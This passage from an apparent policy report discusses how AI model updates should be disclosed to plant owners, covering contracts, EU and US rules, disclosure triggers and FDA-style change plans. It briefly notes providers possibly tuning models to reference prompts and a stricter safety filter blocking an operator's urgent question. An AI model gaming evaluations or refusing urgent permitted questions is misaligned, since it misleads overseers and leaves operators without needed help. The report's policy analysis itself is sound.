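| Supplier to waterworks | Instructions that describe planned changes and necessary maintenance, including software updates | The supplier need not announce each planned change on the day it happens |
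| Waterworks to operators | The owner's own procedures and employment law | The owner cannot pass on what nobody has told it |

Schnurr notes that a company using a model through a cloud service has a contract with the host but perhaps none with the model's provider. With ABB's Genix Copilot, for example, news of a change at OpenAI might have to pass through Microsoft and ABB before it reached a plant. If Microsoft and ABB each took two weeks to study a 60-day notice before forwarding it, the plant would have 32 days' warning.

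If the same product advised operators at the example reactor, most of these duties would not apply, because chemical plants are not on the Act's list. The provider would still have to maintain its documentation for the supplier, but what the owner received would depend almost entirely on the contract.

An owner that builds its own assistant may be entitled to more information than one that buys a finished product. If a waterworks connects a general-purpose assistant to its chlorine pumps, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the company that supplied the assistant must normally cooperate with it. Under the amended Act, this cooperation includes providing technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. However, the waterworks must also take on the conformity assessment and a provider's other duties. The supplier can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly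 specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

### What contracts promise and forbid

The US process safety rule makes the plant owner responsible for reviewing changes, so for most process plants the supplier's duty to give notice depends on the contract. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC advises owners to negotiate for details of a product's AI features, the location of its models, control over switching features off, and a warning if the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice. It does not suggest a clause requiring notice of model updates, so owners would have to add one themselves.

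Providers' published policies are clearest about retirement. The notice periods described earlier, such as Anthropic's 60 days and OpenAI's six months, give customers a date by which they must move. The policies cover changes to a model that keeps its name in much less detail. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine providers keep a public changelog, but only two flag changes relevant to safety, such as a new refusal policy. Two publish the log in a machine-readable form. An automation supplier that uses any of the others needs an employee to check a web page.

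Service terms can also make it harder for customers to find out for themselves. The restrictions at six of the nine providers, mentioned earlier, take two forms, and both may deter outside testing:

| Provider | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Cohere | Prohibits use of the service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes" |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI | Restrict the development of competing products, in language that could extend to benchmarking |
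| Meta, DeepSeek, AI21 | No such restriction found |

Companies do enforce these clauses. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under its rule on competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among the reasons. Unlike OpenAI, a waterworks that replays 200 alarms does not compete directly with Anthropic. An automation supplier that develops its own industrial models is a less clear case, because it might use the same test results to check an update and to improve a competing product. A contract for a control-room assistant should therefore explicitly allow the supplier and the plant owner to run regression tests, store the results and share them with each other.

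The contract can also cover the five questions at the start of this section. The plant owner rarely has enough bargaining power to change a large model provider's terms, but it can ask the automation supplier to give 60 days' notice of any change the supplier controls and to forward the provider's notices within two working days. The owner can also ask for the right to keep the old version until it has finished its tests or the provider retires that version.

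### Two proposals for disclosure rules

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers. Under the capability trigger, the provider must repeat its safety evaluation when a model's benchmark results or refusals shift by more than a set amount, or when the model gains a dangerous ability. Under the drift trigger, the provider must update its documentation when answers to a large fixed set of prompts move past a threshold. Under the component trigger, the provider must disclose, within a fixed period, any change to parts such as the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing or computing budget.

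The component trigger is the most useful one for a plant because it does not depend on anyone's judgement of the effect. It would have covered two of the three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code, but perhaps not the third, which was a bug. A provider cannot announce a fault it has not noticed, so a plant would still need its own replays even under a strict disclosure rule.

The other two triggers depend on which prompts the provider tests. A general benchmark is unlikely to include questions about steam valves, so a model could get worse at advising on the reactor without reaching either threshold. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that providers may tune their models to the reference prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

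They combine the triggers with a legal safe harbour for public-interest benchmarking. The safe harbour could require testers to publish their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial motive. The last condition would probably exclude an automation supplier's acceptance tests, so plants would still need permission to test in their contracts.

The second proposal comes from The Future Society, a non-profit, which analysed 143 updates by Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* sorts the updates into eight types and estimates that 61.1 percent could increase systemic risk, for example through new features or wider availability. Only 4.8 percent focused on improving safety and security. Neither figure corresponds to a whole number of updates out of 143, so the percentages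 were probably calculated from a different total.

The analysis relies on the companies' changelogs, which by definition leave out silent updates. It also includes product launches such as the Gemini app for iPhones, which would not affect a control room. The 61.1 percent figure is therefore an estimate of how many announced changes deserve a closer look, not how many caused harm.

The Future Society, which wants to encourage safety updates, proposes a full risk assessment for updates that add capabilities, features or platforms, and a simplified one or none for minor performance improvements. This sensibly limits providers' work, but a plant would need to rank updates differently. A stricter safety filter is a safety improvement for the provider but could block an operator's urgent question, and a small performance improvement could make a reactor oscillate. Providers can use the proposed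 ranking to decide how much to test, but they should still announce the changes they consider minor.

### Plans approved in advance

American medical device regulation has a working system for software that changes often. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another application.

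The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the intended modifications. The second sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, including the criteria each must meet. The third assesses their benefits and risks. The earlier approval does not cover a change that falls outside the plan or fails its tests.

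A plant owner and an automation supplier could write a similar plan for the reactor assistant. It might allow new snapshots from the same model family if they meet the behavioural specification from the previous section and produce no new dangerous answers in the plant's replay. The supplier would give 60 days' notice and keep the old version available throughout. Switching to another provider's model or letting the assistant write setpoints directly would need a full review. The owner would examine the plan once and then check each update against it, which takes less time than reviewing every update from scratch.

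The comparison has two weaknesses. A device manufacturer can promise to test each version before release only if it controls when the new version goes into use. An automation supplier that calls an alias lacks that control, so such a plan requires version pinning. The FDA also reviews the manufacturer's plan, whereas the American process safety rule has no provision for OSHA to do so. The plant's engineers would have to judge whether the tests were demanding enough, perhaps with help from an outside specialist.

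### Objections to a duty of notice

Providers can object that customers would receive too many notices and stop reading them. The 143 updates in The Future Society's analysis amount to about 1.8 a month for each of the five companies, and a rule that covered every change of system prompt or routing would produce many more. Most would not affect any given plant. If providers published the notices in a standard machine-readable format, the automation supplier could select those that affect its product. It could then replay its test cases and send plant owners a full notice only when answers had changed or the model itself was new. The other changes would stay in a log that engineers could consult after an incident.

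Urgent security fixes are a stronger objection to a duty of notice. If a provider discovers a way to bypass its safeguards, 60 days' notice would give attackers 60 days to use it. Even a detailed notice on the day of the fix could help them attack customers whose systems still use an older version. The duty therefore needs an exception, but only for the advance warning and the technical details. The provider can still announce "We changed the safety classifier at 14:00 UTC", which would be of little help to an attacker but would let the plant know to replay its emergency cases that afternoon. To keep providers from calling any inconvenient update urgent, the exception must also set a deadline for this notice, perhaps 24 hours after the change, and require them to explain the urgency later.

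The last objection concerns trade secrets, which European law explicitly protects. A provider may not want rivals to see its system prompt or learn how it trained a new version. Most of the notice does not require disclosing either. The date, the affected component, the version identifiers and the retirement date reveal very little about how a model works.

Evidence of an update's effect is more sensitive, because test results can expose weaknesses to competitors and attackers. Schnurr suggests publishing general information, sharing more sensitive details under a confidentiality agreement, and giving the most sensitive to a regulator or a trusted third party. The first two would work for a plant. The last would help only if the recipient told the plant's owner enough to decide whether to accept the update. A provider that wants to keep its test results private could instead give the supplier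 early access to the new version and permission to test it.
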